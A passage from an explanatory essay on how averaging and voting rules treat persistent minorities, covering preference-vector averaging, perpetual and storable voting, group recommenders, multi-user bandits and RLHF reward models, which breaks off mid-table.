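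Averaging hurts small minorities most. When the two camps' preference vectors are 150° apart, a minority of 40% wins 25.5% of disputes, while a minority of 10% wins only 2.3%.

### When the camps exaggerate

These figures apply when each camp reports its true vector. Feffer and colleagues also consider the case where each camp can report any vector of length 1 and wants the mean to point as close as possible to its true vector. They show that whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the mean point exactly in the direction of the majority's true vector.

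Suppose the three report a vector at 90° to what the seven really want. If the seven tilt their own report 25.4° the other way, the sideways parts of the two reports cancel, because 0.7 × sin 25.4° = 0.3. The average then points exactly in the direction the seven want.

On the dial, the seven couldn't do this because no report could go below 0. A direction has no lowest value, so the seven can always report one beyond the direction they want. Because they have more weight, they can exaggerate enough to bring the average to the direction they want.

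The majority therefore wins every dispute in any pure equilibrium, meaning one in which each camp chooses a single report instead of randomising. If the mean favoured any other option, the majority could do better by changing its report, so the situation wouldn't be an equilibrium.

The minority can't overcome this by exaggerating its own report in response. With 30% of the people, it can turn the mean by at most 25.4° from whatever the majority reports. The majority has already shifted its report that far in the opposite direction, so the minority's most effective report only brings the mean back to what the majority actually wants.

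Such an equilibrium exists exactly when the angle between the camps' true vectors is less than

180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α))

The limit is 173.6° for a minority of 10%, 154.6° for one of 30% and 138.2° for one of 40%. Beyond the limit, the majority leans so far that the minority would do better to pull the mean the other way. The majority would then want to lean to the other side, and neither camp ever settles on a report. The theorem doesn't predict who wins in these cases.

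Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a camp don't need to coordinate. This is plausible, since if the mean leans towards the three, each of the seven has a reason to shift their answer the other way, and together they outweigh the three. But they need to know roughly where the mean points. Visitors to the Moral Machine had no idea that anyone would average their answers to steer a car, so the calculation for honest reports fits that dataset better. The strategic result is more worrying for something like a committee that regularly resets the weights in a formula for allocating grants.

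Replacing the mean with a median doesn't help the minority here. Feffer and colleagues consider the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle report for each weight separately. In their model, this gives people no reason to lie, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

### Which results survive more realistic assumptions

The restriction to two dimensions matters least. Any two vectors lie in a common plane, even if each has 23 weights, so the agreement formula still applies. Feffer and colleagues prove that any pure equilibrium also lies in that plane.

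The assumption that options are spread symmetrically matters more. In the meeting-room example, if the rooms on offer differ three times as much in quiet as in light, the three win 57.9% of disputes instead of 25.8%. If the rooms differ three times as much in light as in quiet, the three win only 9%. The percentages in the table are therefore not forecasts for any real set of choices, and a minority doesn't always get less than its share. Whatever the options, though, the mean has the majority's direction and the minority loses every dispute if the camps are exactly opposed or the majority has successfully offset the minority's report.

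These results also depend partly on the assumption that each camp is uniform. Suppose instead that one of the seven cares only about light, three have vectors 45° to one side of that person's, and three have vectors 45° to the other side. The three in the minority remain united at 90° from the middle member. Because the majority's pulls partly cancel, the mean is 29.8° from the middle member's vector instead of 23.2°, and the minority wins 33% of its disputes with that member, slightly more than its share of the group. Division within the minority has the opposite effect, moving the mean towards the majority. Feffer and colleagues are right that variation within the camps doesn't make the unfairness disappear, but it can change who benefits. The strategic result also becomes harder to apply, because a divided majority has no single direction to defend.

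The most doubtful assumption, at least for the Moral Machine, is that every vector has the same length. Noothigattu and colleagues didn't impose equal lengths when they averaged the fitted weights. In their model, doubling all of a person's weights leaves their favourite option unchanged but makes their choices more predictable. Someone who answers consistently therefore tends to get a longer vector than someone who doesn't, and has more influence on the mean.

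If the three want the opposite of what the seven want and have vectors three times as long, their vectors add up to a length of 9 against 7, and the three win every dispute. A designer could prevent this by scaling all vectors to length 1 before averaging, but that would ignore any real difference in how strongly people feel. The fitted lengths are probably a poor measure of that difference anyway, because about 14 answers are too few to determine 23 weights.

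The majority's guaranteed win under strategic reporting also depends on capping vector length. Without a cap, each camp could cancel the other's report by sending a long enough vector of its own, so no pure equilibrium would exist unless the camps already agreed.

### Restoring the compromise

A designer can average angles instead, which avoids the mismatch between 30% of a straight line and 30% of an angle. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) studies this rule and calls it the angular mean. It picks the direction that minimizes the weighted sum of squared angles to people's vectors, whereas the ordinary mean uses squared straight-line distances.

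With two camps 150° apart, the angular mean turns 45° from the majority's vector towards the minority's, compared with 18.8° for the ordinary mean. Since 45 is 30% of 150, the three win 30% of disputes. The same holds at every other angle. (At exactly 180° there is more than one best direction, so the rule needs a tie-break.)

Baharav and colleagues prove a more general guarantee for any number of camps and features. If the options are spread symmetrically, a camp that makes up a share α of the people will, in the long run, agree with the resulting rankings on at least a share α of all pairs. With the ordinary mean, a camp can disagree with the ranking of every pair.

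The guarantee assumes that people report their true vectors. If the three honestly report a vector 90° from what the seven want, the seven can report one about 39° to the other side of their true preference, and the angular mean will be exactly what the majority wants. So although the rule corrects the geometry, it still gives people a reason to exaggerate.

On three real datasets, including the Moral Machine's, Baharav and colleagues found that people's vectors were fairly similar, and all five rules they compared easily gave everyone their proportional share. This suggests that the extreme cases in the table are uncommon in such data. But their measure is easy to pass because it counts all pairs, including those on which nobody disagrees. If the camps are 90° apart and the group adopts the majority's vector, the three people in the minority lose every dispute but still agree with half of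 all results, well above the 30% the measure requires.

When Baharav and colleagues selected subsets of the data with more disagreement, the angular mean gave the worst-served people a much better share than the ordinary mean did. A rule that can adjust its ranking for each batch of options did better still, so a fixed set of weights gives worse results, even if it is easier to inspect.

Another way to keep a compromise is to settle several disputes together. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (Lederer, Peters and Wąs, 2024) studies a rule that chooses the ranking with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances from the rankings people submit. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently. In one example, a ranking of six hotels by price and another by guest score disagree on 10 pairs. With weights of 70% and 30%, the rule follows price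 on 7 of those pairs and guest score on 3. The better-known Kemeny rule, which doesn't square the distances, returns the ranking by price.

The squared rule is only approximately proportional when there are more than two different rankings. It also needs enough disagreements to divide between the groups. If the seven and the three disagree on two pairs, each group gets its way on one. If they disagree on only one pair, the seven get their way, because no rule that treats everyone alike can give the three 30% of a single yes-or-no decision, except by drawing lots.

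## What happens to people who are outnumbered every time?

A group that makes ten yes-or-no decisions can let its three-person minority win three of them. Whether it should do so depends on whether the same people keep losing.

Suppose the ten people vote on a hundred questions and every vote splits seven to three. Each vote has three losers, so there are 300 losses in all. If the three losers vary at random from vote to vote, each person loses about 30 votes, and almost everyone loses between 20 and 40. If the same three always lose, each of them loses 100 votes and the other seven lose none. In both cases the group satisfies 70% of its members' wishes, so a group that tracks only that figure can't tell the two cases apart.

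Averaging slows this build-up but doesn't stop it. If the camps on the heating dial reshuffle every day, so that everyone spends 30% of days on the smaller side, a target of 38 leaves each person 25.2 points from their wish on an average day. If the camps never change, then after a hundred days the distances add up to 1,800 points for each of the seven and 4,200 for each of the three. Under the median, the totals would be 0 and 6,000. (Adding up distances treats the hundredth cold day as exactly as bad as the first. People may get used to a cold room, or resent it more each time.)

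Under majority rule, a minority that is outnumbered on every issue has no effect on the results. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) gives the example of 100 citizens, of whom the same 55 always disagree with the same 45. The 55 would win every vote, just as they would if the 45 could not vote.

### Is an equal vote enough?

The legal scholar Lani Guinier made the best-known case against this in *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994). She describes her four-year-old son's answer to a puzzle in a children's magazine. Six children are choosing a game, and four raise their hands for tag and two for hide-and-seek. The magazine asks which game they will play. Her son answers that they will play both, first tag and then hide-and-seek.

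Lani Guinier thought majority rule was fair as long as majorities shifted. Winners who might lose the next vote have a reason to treat the losers well, but a fixed majority does not. Briffault recounts in *Lani Guinier and the Dilemmas of American Democracy* how these ideas became a national controversy in 1993, when President Clinton nominated her to a civil rights post and the Wall Street Journal labelled her a "quota queen". The label was misleading, since her proposals avoided quotas. According to *The Millian Thoughts of Lani Guinier*, they kept both majority rule and one person, one vote, and protected people with minority opinions whatever their race.

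The philosopher Thomas Christiano distinguishes being outnumbered every time from being deliberately oppressed. A majority may sincerely try to treat a minority well by the majority's own standards, and the minority may still never live under arrangements that make sense to it. He thinks that democratic decisions have authority because they treat people as equals, and that this authority is weaker over people who always lose.

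Losing one vote matters much less than being outnumbered every time. *A Place at the Table, or the Whole Damn Dining Room?* (2018) gives the example of American men's colleges that began admitting women between 1955 and 1975. Many staff and former students objected, but almost all opposition disappeared once their predictions proved wrong. Disagreement becomes a concern when it persists and shapes all of the factions' political dealings with each other.

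Political minorities often get something by trading votes, supporting another group's project in return for support for their own. A persistent minority has nothing to trade. As Casella and colleagues point out, each of the 55 already wins every vote, so any deal that let the 45 win even one would make the 55 worse off.

Defenders of majority rule can reply that an equal say doesn't entitle anybody to an equal share of wins. Each of the three has one vote, like everyone else, and they lose because more people disagree with them. No single member of the seven has more power than any of the three, since one person changing sides would only turn seven against three into six against four. If losing often entitled people to a win, anyone with an unusual taste could claim one.

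The reply is right that the three aren't owed half the decisions, but they may still be owed some, because majority voting is not the only way to give people an equal say. The group could draw one of the ten names for each decision and let that person choose. Everyone would have the same chance of deciding, and the three would get their way about 30% of the time. Gafni and Golan (2024), in *Beyond Proportional Individual Guarantees for Binary Perpetual Voting*, make this comparison for a parliament in which the same 51 members out of 100 support almost every proposal. Under majority voting, those members get their way on thousands of decisions, while a random draw would give them only slightly more than half. Both rules give members an equal say, so equality alone isn't enough to choose between them.

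Some persistent minorities also have a weaker claim than others to getting their way. Three people who like a warm room have a good case for getting one sometimes, but three people who want to exclude a colleague from it don't, however often they lose.

### A steady compromise or taking turns

A group split 70–30 between setting a dial to 20 and setting it to 80 can respect that split in two ways. It can leave the dial at the average, 38, every day, or set it to 20 on seven days out of ten and to 80 on the other three. Random dictatorship, which draws a name each morning and uses that person's preferred setting, gives the same proportions on average.

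Each camp's average distance from what it wants is the same under both arrangements. Under turns, the seven are 60 points from what they want on 30% of days, an average of 18, and the three are 60 points away on 70% of days, an average of 42. The choice therefore depends on how harm grows with distance.

| Average harm per day | 38 every day, each of the seven | 38 every day, each of the three | Turns, each of the seven | Turns, each of the three |
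|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm equals distance | 18 | 42 | 18 | 42 |
| Harm equals distance squared | 324 | 1,764 | 1,080 | 2,520 |
| Any miss counts as 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If harm grows with the square of distance, all ten people prefer the steady compromise to taking turns. Taking turns varies the setting around 38, which adds its day-to-day variance of 756 to the expected squared distance for everyone in both camps.

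If only an exact match has any value, all ten people prefer taking turns, since a dial set at 38 satisfies nobody. Choosing a film or a meeting time is closer to this case. More generally, both camps prefer the compromise when each further point of distance from their preferred setting hurts more than the last, and prefer taking turns when the first few points cause most of the harm. The seven and the three can disagree completely about the temperature and still agree on how to settle the dispute, provided that harm grows with distance in the same way for all of them.

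People in the middle are worse off when the group takes turns. A visitor who likes 50 would be 12 points from a steady 38, but 30 points from the setting every day if it alternated between 20 and 80.

Taking turns by random draw looks better when people exaggerate. If everybody exaggerates under the average rule, the target falls to 30, which is 50 points from what the three want. Under random dictatorship, the group draws a name and that person gets whatever they ask for, so nobody gains by lying. The three would then be 42 points away on average. Even if harm grows with the square of distance, they would do almost as well with turns (an average squared distance of 2,520) as with the exaggerated average (2,500).

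A random draw also leaves the result to luck. In any ten days, the three have a 2.8% chance of getting no turn and a 12.1% chance of getting exactly one. A fixed rota removes that risk, but somebody has to draw it up, and real groups rarely split into the same two camps on every question.

### Giving past losers more weight

Perpetual voting uses a calculation instead of a rota. The computer scientist Martin Lackner introduced it in 2020 for groups that make a series of decisions without knowing what will come up next. In each round, everyone marks the options they approve of, and the outcome depends on both these approvals and who has won before.

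In one of Lackner's rules, a person who has approved of *s* past outcomes has a weight of 1/(1 + *s*), so everybody starts at 1 and drops to 1/2 after one win, 1/3 after two, and so on. The option whose supporters have the largest total weight wins. Here are ten rounds in which the seven always want one option and the three always want the other.

| Round | Total weight of the seven | Total weight of the three | Winner |
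|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 3.00 | The seven |
| 2 | 3.50 | 3.00 | The seven |
| 3 | 2.33 | 3.00 | The three |
| 4 | 2.33 | 1.50 | The seven |
| 5 | 1.75 | 1.50 | The seven |
| 6 | 1.40 | 1.50 | The three |
| 7 | 1.40 | 1.00 | The seven |
| 8 | 1.17 | 1.00 | The seven |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie |
| 10 | 0.88 or 1.00 | 1.00 or 0.75 | Whoever lost round 9 |

The seven win seven rounds and the three win three, however the group breaks the tie. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner and Maly, 2021) proves that when the camps never change, this rule gives the same result as the D'Hondt method, which many countries use to divide parliamentary seats among parties.

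In round 3, each of the seven has a third of a vote and each of the three has a full vote. Someone who thinks people must count equally in every round will object. The rule still treats everyone alike over the whole sequence, because anyone who had won as often would have the same weight. The group has to choose whether equality applies to each decision or to all of them together.

The rule can also make a minority wait a long time for a win. Suppose the ten people first agree on a hundred decisions, such as renewing the lease or fixing a leak, and only then start to disagree about the heating. Everyone has 100 past wins and a weight of 1/101, so one more win hardly changes a person's weight. The seven would win the next 135 disputes before the three won one. Lackner and Maly show that no rule that bases weights only on past wins, or only on past losses, can limit the length of losing streaks.

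Anyone who controls the agenda could exploit this by adding decisions that everybody supports. Leaving unanimous decisions out of the count may not prevent this, because a single dissenter would be enough to bring a decision back in.

Voters can also manipulate the count. In round 1, one of the seven could pretend to support the minority's option. The majority would still win, six to four, but this person would count as having lost and would start round 2 with a weight of 1 instead of 1/2. If members of the majority keep doing this, a minority that votes honestly could wait longer to win.

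### What a united group is owed

A fair share is easy to define when there are two fixed camps. In practice, groups form around one issue and dissolve on the next, so *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) defines what any subset of voters can claim.

Suppose *n* people make *T* decisions, one per round. A subset of them agrees in a round if all its members approve of the same option. If it agrees in *k* rounds and has at least ℓ × *n*/*k* members, it is entitled to ℓ decisions. Three people out of ten who agree in all ten rounds are entitled to three decisions. If they agree in only five rounds, they are entitled to one, because one decision requires two members and two decisions require four.

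There are two ways to check whether a group has received its decisions:

- Proportional justified representation (PJR) requires at least ℓ rounds in which some member of the group approves of the outcome. It can be a different member each time.
- Extended justified representation (EJR) requires at least one particular member to approve of at least ℓ outcomes.

The difference between PJR and EJR matters when a group's wins are divided among its members. In an example from Chandak and colleagues, two of four voters agree in all eight rounds, so they are entitled to four decisions. Both approve of option *a*, but the first also approves of *b* and the second of *c*. Choosing *b* twice and *c* twice meets PJR, although each of them approves of only two outcomes. EJR requires at least one of them to approve of four. Guaranteeing every member as many approved outcomes as the group is entitled to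 would be better still, but in some cases no sequence of decisions can do that.

Both requirements have weak versions that protect only groups whose members agree in every round. The rules differ in how much information they need in advance.

| Rule | What it needs to know | Weak PJR | PJR | Weak EJR | EJR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lackner's 1/(1 + past wins) | Past rounds | No | No | No | No |
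| Sequential Phragmén | Past rounds | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Method of Equal Shares | Past rounds and the number of rounds | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Proportional Approval Voting | Everyone's wishes in all rounds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lackner's rule is proportional when the two camps are fixed but fails all four requirements in general. Sequential Phragmén, based on a method that Phragmén proposed in 1894 for the Swedish parliament, does better with the same information. Each decision creates one unit of load, which the rule shares among the winning option's supporters. It picks the option whose supporters would end up with the lowest load. In the first round, the seven would carry 1/7 each and the three 1/3 each, so the seven win. They also win the second round, with 2/7 each. In the third, another win would bring them to 3/7 each, so the three win with 1/3 each.

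The Method of Equal Shares gives everyone an equal budget, and the winning option's supporters split the price of each decision. A minority can still get nothing if the majority spends its budget in the rounds where the minority agrees. Suppose 100 people make ten decisions at a price of 10 each, and everyone starts with a budget of 1. Seventy people agree throughout, while the other thirty agree with each other in the first seven rounds and then want thirty different things. The seventy win the first seven rounds because a decision costs them 1/7 each, less than the 1/3 each it would cost the thirty, and they then run out of money. The thirty still have their full budgets, but none of them can pay 10 alone. Standard ways of filling the last three rounds then choose what the seventy want, so the thirty get nothing, although PJR entitles them to two decisions.

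Proportional Approval Voting avoids this by choosing the whole sequence at once. It counts a person's first approved outcome as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, and picks the sequence with the highest total. No rule can meet EJR without knowing people's future wishes, so a committee that meets every week can't guarantee EJR, the strongest guarantee in the table.

An election ballot with many contests does collect voters' wishes on all of them at once. Chandak and colleagues tested the rules on anonymised ballots from the 2022 general elections in 14 Colorado counties and one in California. Proportional Approval Voting spread satisfaction more evenly than choosing the most popular option in each contest, and it reduced average satisfaction by an almost negligible amount. The test used ballots that had already been cast, so it doesn't show how people would vote if they knew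 a proportional rule would combine their choices.

AIhub's *Proportional aggregation of preferences for sequential decision making* (2024) describes a test of the same approach on Moral Machine data. The test treated each country as one voter, with a preference model trained on about 200 comparisons. A single model trained on answers from every country behaved much like majority voting. Combining separate models by proportional rules reduced inequality between countries but slightly lowered average satisfaction.

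### How long can a losing streak last?

A minority can get its fair share of wins and still have to wait for them. In the running example with ten rounds, the majority of seven wins the first seven rounds under Equal Shares, and the minority of three wins the last three.

Lackner and Maly measure the longest run of decisions in which a person approves of none of the outcomes. In a group of ten, the run can reach 18 decisions under Phragmén's rule. Under Perpetual Reset, which adds 1 to a person's weight after each loss and returns it to 1 after a win, the limit is 17. If the members take turns choosing, the limit is nine, but each decision depends on one person's opinion.

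These are worst cases for individuals. A lone dissenter in a group of ten can't expect to win much more often than once every ten rounds. In the running example, the three never wait more than three rounds under Phragmén's rule.

Short waits can conflict with proportional shares. Suppose six people always disagree with four under Perpetual Reset. The six win first, then the four have a weight of 2 each and win 8 to 6. The six then have a weight of 2 each and win 12 to 4. The two camps keep alternating, so 40% of the group gets half the decisions. Another of Lackner's rules, Perpetual Consensus, keeps shares proportional between fixed camps and limits losing streaks. It raises everyone's weight by 1 in each round, then subtracts a total of *n*, the size of the group, split equally among the winners. Unanimous decisions therefore leave the weights unchanged. In the running example, the three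 win three rounds out of ten and never lose more than three in a row.

Limiting how many times any one person loses is harder. With two permanent camps, one must lose at least half the time. Suppose seven people oppose three over ten rounds. Strict alternation gives everyone five losses. If the majority wins seven rounds and the minority wins three, each person in the minority loses seven times. Under majority voting, each of them loses all ten. The total number of losses across the group falls from 50 under alternation to 42 under the 7–3 split and 30 under majority voting. The same conflict between limiting the worst-off person's losses and limiting the group's total separates the midpoint, the average and the median on a dial.

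*Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer, 2025) proves that lasting conflict between people is the only obstacle to keeping everyone's losses low. If each decision has two options and no two people clash in more than *C* of *T* decisions, some rule can limit each person's losses to about √(*CT*), apart from logarithmic factors. With 10,000 decisions and at most one clash between any two people, that limit is on the order of a hundred losses each. The proof doesn't provide a practical way to find such a rule, although a simpler method that multiplies a person's weight after each loss has a weaker guarantee.

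Majority voting can fail badly even when nobody has a regular opponent. Suppose one person faces two new opponents in every round, while everyone else would accept either option. That person loses every vote two to one. A group that looks only for hostile factions would overlook this person.

Gafni and Golan define a guarantee for individuals. A member imagines dividing the decisions into as many bundles as there are people, and an opponent then gives each person one bundle to decide. The member is entitled to as many favourable decisions as they could secure under the worst assignment. With ten decisions in the running example, one of the three can put each decision in its own bundle. Members of their own camp then decide three of them under any assignment, so the entitlement is three. But Gafni and Golan prove that in groups of seven or more, no rule that decides as it goes along can always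 give everyone their entitlement.

These guarantees assume that people vote in every round. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) found that when voters miss rounds, losing streaks get longer and fewer people receive their proportional share. People who keep losing may be the most likely to stay away, which would make their position worse. In the study, software delegates that learned each person's preferences and voted on their behalf when they were absent undid most of the harm caused by missed rounds.

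### Votes that people can save

Perpetual voting counts every win equally, so a minority might win minor decisions, such as the colour of the curtains, but lose important ones, such as the heating. Other rules let people put more votes on the decisions they care about more.

Guinier favoured cumulative voting, which gives each voter as many votes as there are seats to fill and lets them put several on one candidate. If the ten people elect a committee of three, the three people in the minority have nine votes and can give them all to one candidate. The seven in the majority have 21 votes, too few to give three rival candidates more than nine each, so the minority is sure of a seat. Casella, Guo and Jiang (2021), in *Cumulative Voting Increases Minority Turnout and Representation*, predicted that this system would also raise the minority's turnout relative to the majority's, and a laboratory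 experiment in which voting was costly strongly supported the prediction.

Storable votes apply the idea to a series of yes-or-no decisions. Casella and colleagues illustrate it with three proposals that the 55 citizens all support and the 45 all oppose.

| Proposal | Value to each of the 55 if it passes | Value to each of the 45 if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

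Under majority voting, all three proposals pass, with a total value of 330. Rejecting the third would raise the total to 410, because the 45 care about it far more than the 55 do. Now suppose everyone has one regular vote on each proposal and two bonus votes to use wherever they like. If each group puts its bonus votes on the proposal it cares about most, the 45 defeat the third proposal by 135 votes to 55, and the other two pass.

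The 55 may vote strategically. If the 45 put all their bonus votes on the third proposal, the 55 are sure to win the first, so they could put all their own bonus votes on the third too and win it by 165 to 135. They would then win every proposal by voting as if they cared most about the one that matters least to them. But they can't defend every proposal this way. Beating 135 votes takes 81 of their 110 bonus votes, so the 45 could win by moving their bonus votes to a different proposal. The result depends partly on which side better guesses where the other will put its bonus votes.

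A smaller minority needs a longer series of decisions. Suppose our ten people make ten decisions, and each person has one regular vote per decision plus nine bonus votes. If the seven spread their 63 bonus votes as evenly as possible, they have 13 votes on seven of the decisions and 14 on the other three. The three people in the minority need 11 of their 27 bonus votes to beat 13 votes, or 12 to beat 14, so they can win two decisions. That is one fewer than under Lackner's rule, but they can choose which two.

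Storable votes can work even though real voters might find the best strategy too complicated. In the experiments by Casella and colleagues, participants did not always cast the number of votes that theory recommends, but they consistently cast more when a decision was worth more to them. That was enough for the minority's wins and the total payoff to match the predictions. Mistakes reduced minority members' payoffs more, and those members made fewer of them. Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006), in *An experimental study of storable votes*, had already tested the method in groups without a fixed minority, where the total payoff was also close to the predictions despite strategic mistakes.

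Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, estimated how large the effect would be in real elections. During student elections at Columbia University in 2006, they asked voters how much each contest mattered to them and where they would use a single bonus vote if they had one. They then simulated elections by repeatedly resampling the answers. When the minority felt particularly strongly, it had a 15–30% chance of winning at least one contest. When it did win, total welfare had an 85–95% chance of rising. If both sides felt equally strongly, the benefit was smaller and less certain. These are modest gains from one bonus vote. The question was also hypothetical, so voters had little reason to hide their priorities.

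Quadratic voting, promoted by the economist Glen Weyl and others, charges more for each additional vote on the same issue. One vote costs one credit, two cost four in total and three cost nine. Suppose each vote has the same probability *q* of changing the result. Casting *x* votes on a proposal worth *v* to the voter then brings an expected gain of *qvx* and costs *x*² credits. If a credit is worth *c* when spent elsewhere, the best choice is *x* = *qv*/(2*c*), so people cast votes in proportion to how much they care.

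In the three-proposal example, 14 credits each would buy exactly three, two and one votes. The 55 would win the first two proposals by 165 to 45 and 110 to 90, and lose the third by 55 to 135. These totals match the total values in the table, so the group makes the choice with the highest total value each time. This relies on *q* being the same for every proposal. In a small group where everyone knows which vote will be close, people would still have a reason to concentrate their credits on it.

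Both systems are an improvement on asking people how strongly they feel. If the weight of a report depended on the answer, everyone could claim to care ten times as much as they do. With a fixed budget, people who exaggerate on one issue lose influence on others. But that loss matters little to someone who doesn't care about the other issues. If one of the seven cares only mildly about the heating and not at all about anything else, they can spend their whole budget on it, just as someone who gets ill from the cold can.

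## What has been measured in recommenders and language models that average their users?

Recommenders and language models rarely let users decide where to use their influence, as storable votes and quadratic voting do. A developer collects ratings or comparisons and picks a rule for combining them, and the system acts on the result for everyone. Researchers have tested how these rules affect people with unusual wishes, mostly using invented groups and simulated users.

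### Choosing one restaurant for five people

A group recommender takes ratings from several people and suggests something for all of them. Suppose five friends rate three restaurants from 1 to 5, and one friend has different tastes from the other four.

| Restaurant | Rating from each of the four | Rating from the fifth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 17 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 9 |

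The additive rule recommends the restaurant with the highest total, A. This is the same as choosing the highest average rating, since every total is divided by five. Least misery picks B, the restaurant whose lowest rating is highest. Most pleasure picks C, which has the highest single rating but which four of the five dislike. Approval voting counts the ratings above a threshold, and with a threshold of 3 it picks A. Majority rule uses the rating most people give and also picks A. Under a sixth rule, which researchers in this field call "fairness", the members take turns choosing, so the fifth friend eventually gets C.

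*Evaluating explainable social choice-based aggregation strategies for group recommendation* (Barile, Draws and colleagues, 2023) reports two user studies of how people judge these rules. The first had 399 participants, who each judged one rule. The second had 288 participants and compared four kinds of group: uniform (everyone has similar tastes), divergent (everyone's tastes differ), coalitional (there are two camps) and minority (one member differs from the rest).

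No rule was best for every group. The "most pleasure" rule did worst when one member differed from the rest, as the example suggests, but it was among the best for uniform groups. Turn-taking did well in uniform and coalitional groups, and the additive rule did best in divergent ones. Barile and colleagues suggest the additive rule when the kind of group is unclear.

In both studies, some participants also read an explanation of how the rule worked, but it made no difference to how fair or satisfying they found the result. These studies therefore give developers no reason to expect that outvoted users will accept an average once they understand it.

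### When one person differs from the rest

Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026), in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, repeated the second study's design with 284 new participants and added a seventh option, in which a language model chose one of the six rules for each group. They had trained this model on the earlier participants' judgments to predict how people would react to each rule's recommendation.

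Participants saw fictitious groups of five people who had each rated ten restaurants. They then judged, on a scale from −3 to 3, whether a recommendation was fair to everyone, whether the members would be satisfied and whether they would agree on it. Each participant saw recommendations from only one rule.

| Rule | Fairness | Satisfaction | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (average) | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
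| Turn-taking | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Least misery | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Approval voting | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Majority | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Most pleasure | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Rule chosen by the model | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

Across all groups together, the choice of rule had no statistically significant effect on perceived fairness. Group make-up had a large effect, and the rules' relative scores depended on it.

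For the groups with one outlier, the model chose only the additive rule or turn-taking, twice each. Participants expected members of these groups to be more satisfied with the model's choices than with those of majority rule or most pleasure, and expected more agreement than under majority rule. But Waterschoot and colleagues report no significant difference in fairness between rules for these groups, and no advantage for the model over the plain average in satisfaction, agreement or fairness.

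The average did worse in groups with two camps, where participants rated the model's choices as significantly fairer than the average's and more likely to win agreement. The model used a different rule for each of the study's four two-camp groups, including the average once. So the average seems a reasonable choice for a group with a lone dissenter, at least to onlookers, and a weaker one for a group split into two camps.

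Those onlookers had no stake in the result, and someone who had to eat at the restaurant might judge it more harshly than a stranger reading a table of ratings. The participants also judged each rule's fourth choice, because in the scenario the group had already visited the first three. With about 40 participants per rule and answers that varied a lot, a difference smaller than roughly 0.7 points within one kind of group would have been hard to detect. Finding no difference for groups with one outlier is therefore weak evidence that the rules are equally fair.

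### Adding scores or multiplying them

A recommender that keeps choosing for the same people, such as one that picks music for a shared workplace, can learn their tastes. Ahmed and Ghasemi (2026) simulated this in *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* with ten users and ten options. In each round, the system tries two options and every user says which they prefer. An option's score for a user is twice the probability that it beats their favourite in such a comparison. The favourite scores 1, and an option that loses to it three times out of four scores 0.5.

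One study compared three systems. The first maximises the sum of the users' scores, the second maximises their product, and the third uses random dictatorship, playing the favourite of a user picked at random each time.

| What the system does | Total score of the worst-off user | Average total score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the sum | 47,101 | 113,473 |
| Maximises the product | 70,546 | 110,179 |
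| Plays a random user's favourite | 73,567 | 100,076 |

Switching from the sum to the product raised the worst-off user's score by about 50% and lowered the average by 3%. The comparison favoured the sum, because Ahmed and Ghasemi tested two versions of the sum-based system and reported the better result on each measure. Playing random favourites helped the worst-off user slightly more but lowered the average by 12%. This method ignores second choices, so it misses options that many people would have liked almost as much as their favourite.

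Those users had random tastes. In another simulation, Ahmed and Ghasemi gave the same favourite to half of the users, and then to 70% of them. As this majority grew, the system that maximised the sum increasingly favoured it and left the worst-off user with less. The system that maximised the product kept the worst-off user's score high in both cases. The 70% majority was another case of seven against three, but the three had random favourites rather than a shared one.

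Maximising the sum favours the majority even more when the group splits into two united camps. If seven people want only one kind of music and three want only another, the sum is highest when the system never plays what the three want. Maximising the product instead gives their music 30% of the time, the same split as when seven people back one school and three back another.

Ahmed and Ghasemi also used real rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people. They grouped people with similar tastes into five or ten clusters and treated each cluster as one user. With five clusters, the product gave the best result for the worst-off cluster. With ten, playing random favourites did slightly better. Each cluster counted equally whatever its size, so the results are better evidence about protecting unusual tastes than about protecting small numbers of people.

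Learning to be fair takes longer than learning what one person wants. To find out how much someone minds an option, the system must compare it with that person's favourite, which may be worthless to everybody else. Ahmed and Ghasemi prove that, in the worst case, the total shortfall from the best fair policy grows at least as fast as the number of rounds to the power 2/3, so a thousand times as many rounds makes the shortfall about a hundred times as large. For a single set of preferences, the shortfall can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

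### How one reward model averages its raters

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from these comparisons how to score answers, and developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores. If all the comparisons go into one reward model, each answer to a given prompt gets one score, whoever is asking.

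Reward models commonly assume that the probability of a person preferring answer *a* to answer *b* is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))

where *r* is an answer's score. Suppose seven of our ten people always prefer a short answer and three always prefer a long one. The pooled data contain 70% votes for the short answer, so the model fits the data best when the gap between the two scores is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. A population in which each person chose the short answer 70% of the time would produce the same gap. The model can't tell two camps from ten people who are all somewhat undecided.

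The 30% still have some influence at this stage, because the gap would be larger without them. The next stage can remove that influence. Developers usually train the language model to maximise the score minus a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If both answers were equally likely at the start and the penalty has weight *w*, the best policy favours the short answer by odds of (7/3)^(1/*w*) to 1.

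| Penalty weight *w* | Chance of a short answer | Chance of a long answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
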